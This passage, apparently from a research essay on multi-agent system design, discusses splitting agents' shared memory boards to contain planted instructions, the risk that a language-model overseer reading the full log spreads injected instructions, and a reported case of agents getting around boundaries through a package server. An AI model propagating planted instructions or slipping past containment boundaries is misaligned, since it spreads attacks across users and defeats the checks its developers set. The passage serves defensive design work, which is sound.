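How much separate boards hinder agents depends on how well the boards match the work. PatchBoard's agents did best with the smallest views, but the agents in HiddenBench needed one another's facts, which someone would have had to pass between separate boards. A developer could let agents send short factual entries to other boards but require conclusions and instructions to stay on the board where the agents wrote them. That would limit contagion less than complete separation, because factual entries can also be false.

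The full log holds every user's private data, so a break-in would expose more than a break-in to any single board. If the overseer reading the log is a language model, it would also read every planted instruction in the system. If it could write freely to all the boards, it could spread an instruction that the boundaries had contained. Such an overseer should therefore have only a few fixed powers, such as hiding an entry or alerting a person.

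Developers who divide a store also need to divide, in the same way, the file systems, networks and websites that the agents can write to. Otherwise agents may get around the boundaries, as OpenAI's agents did through the package server.
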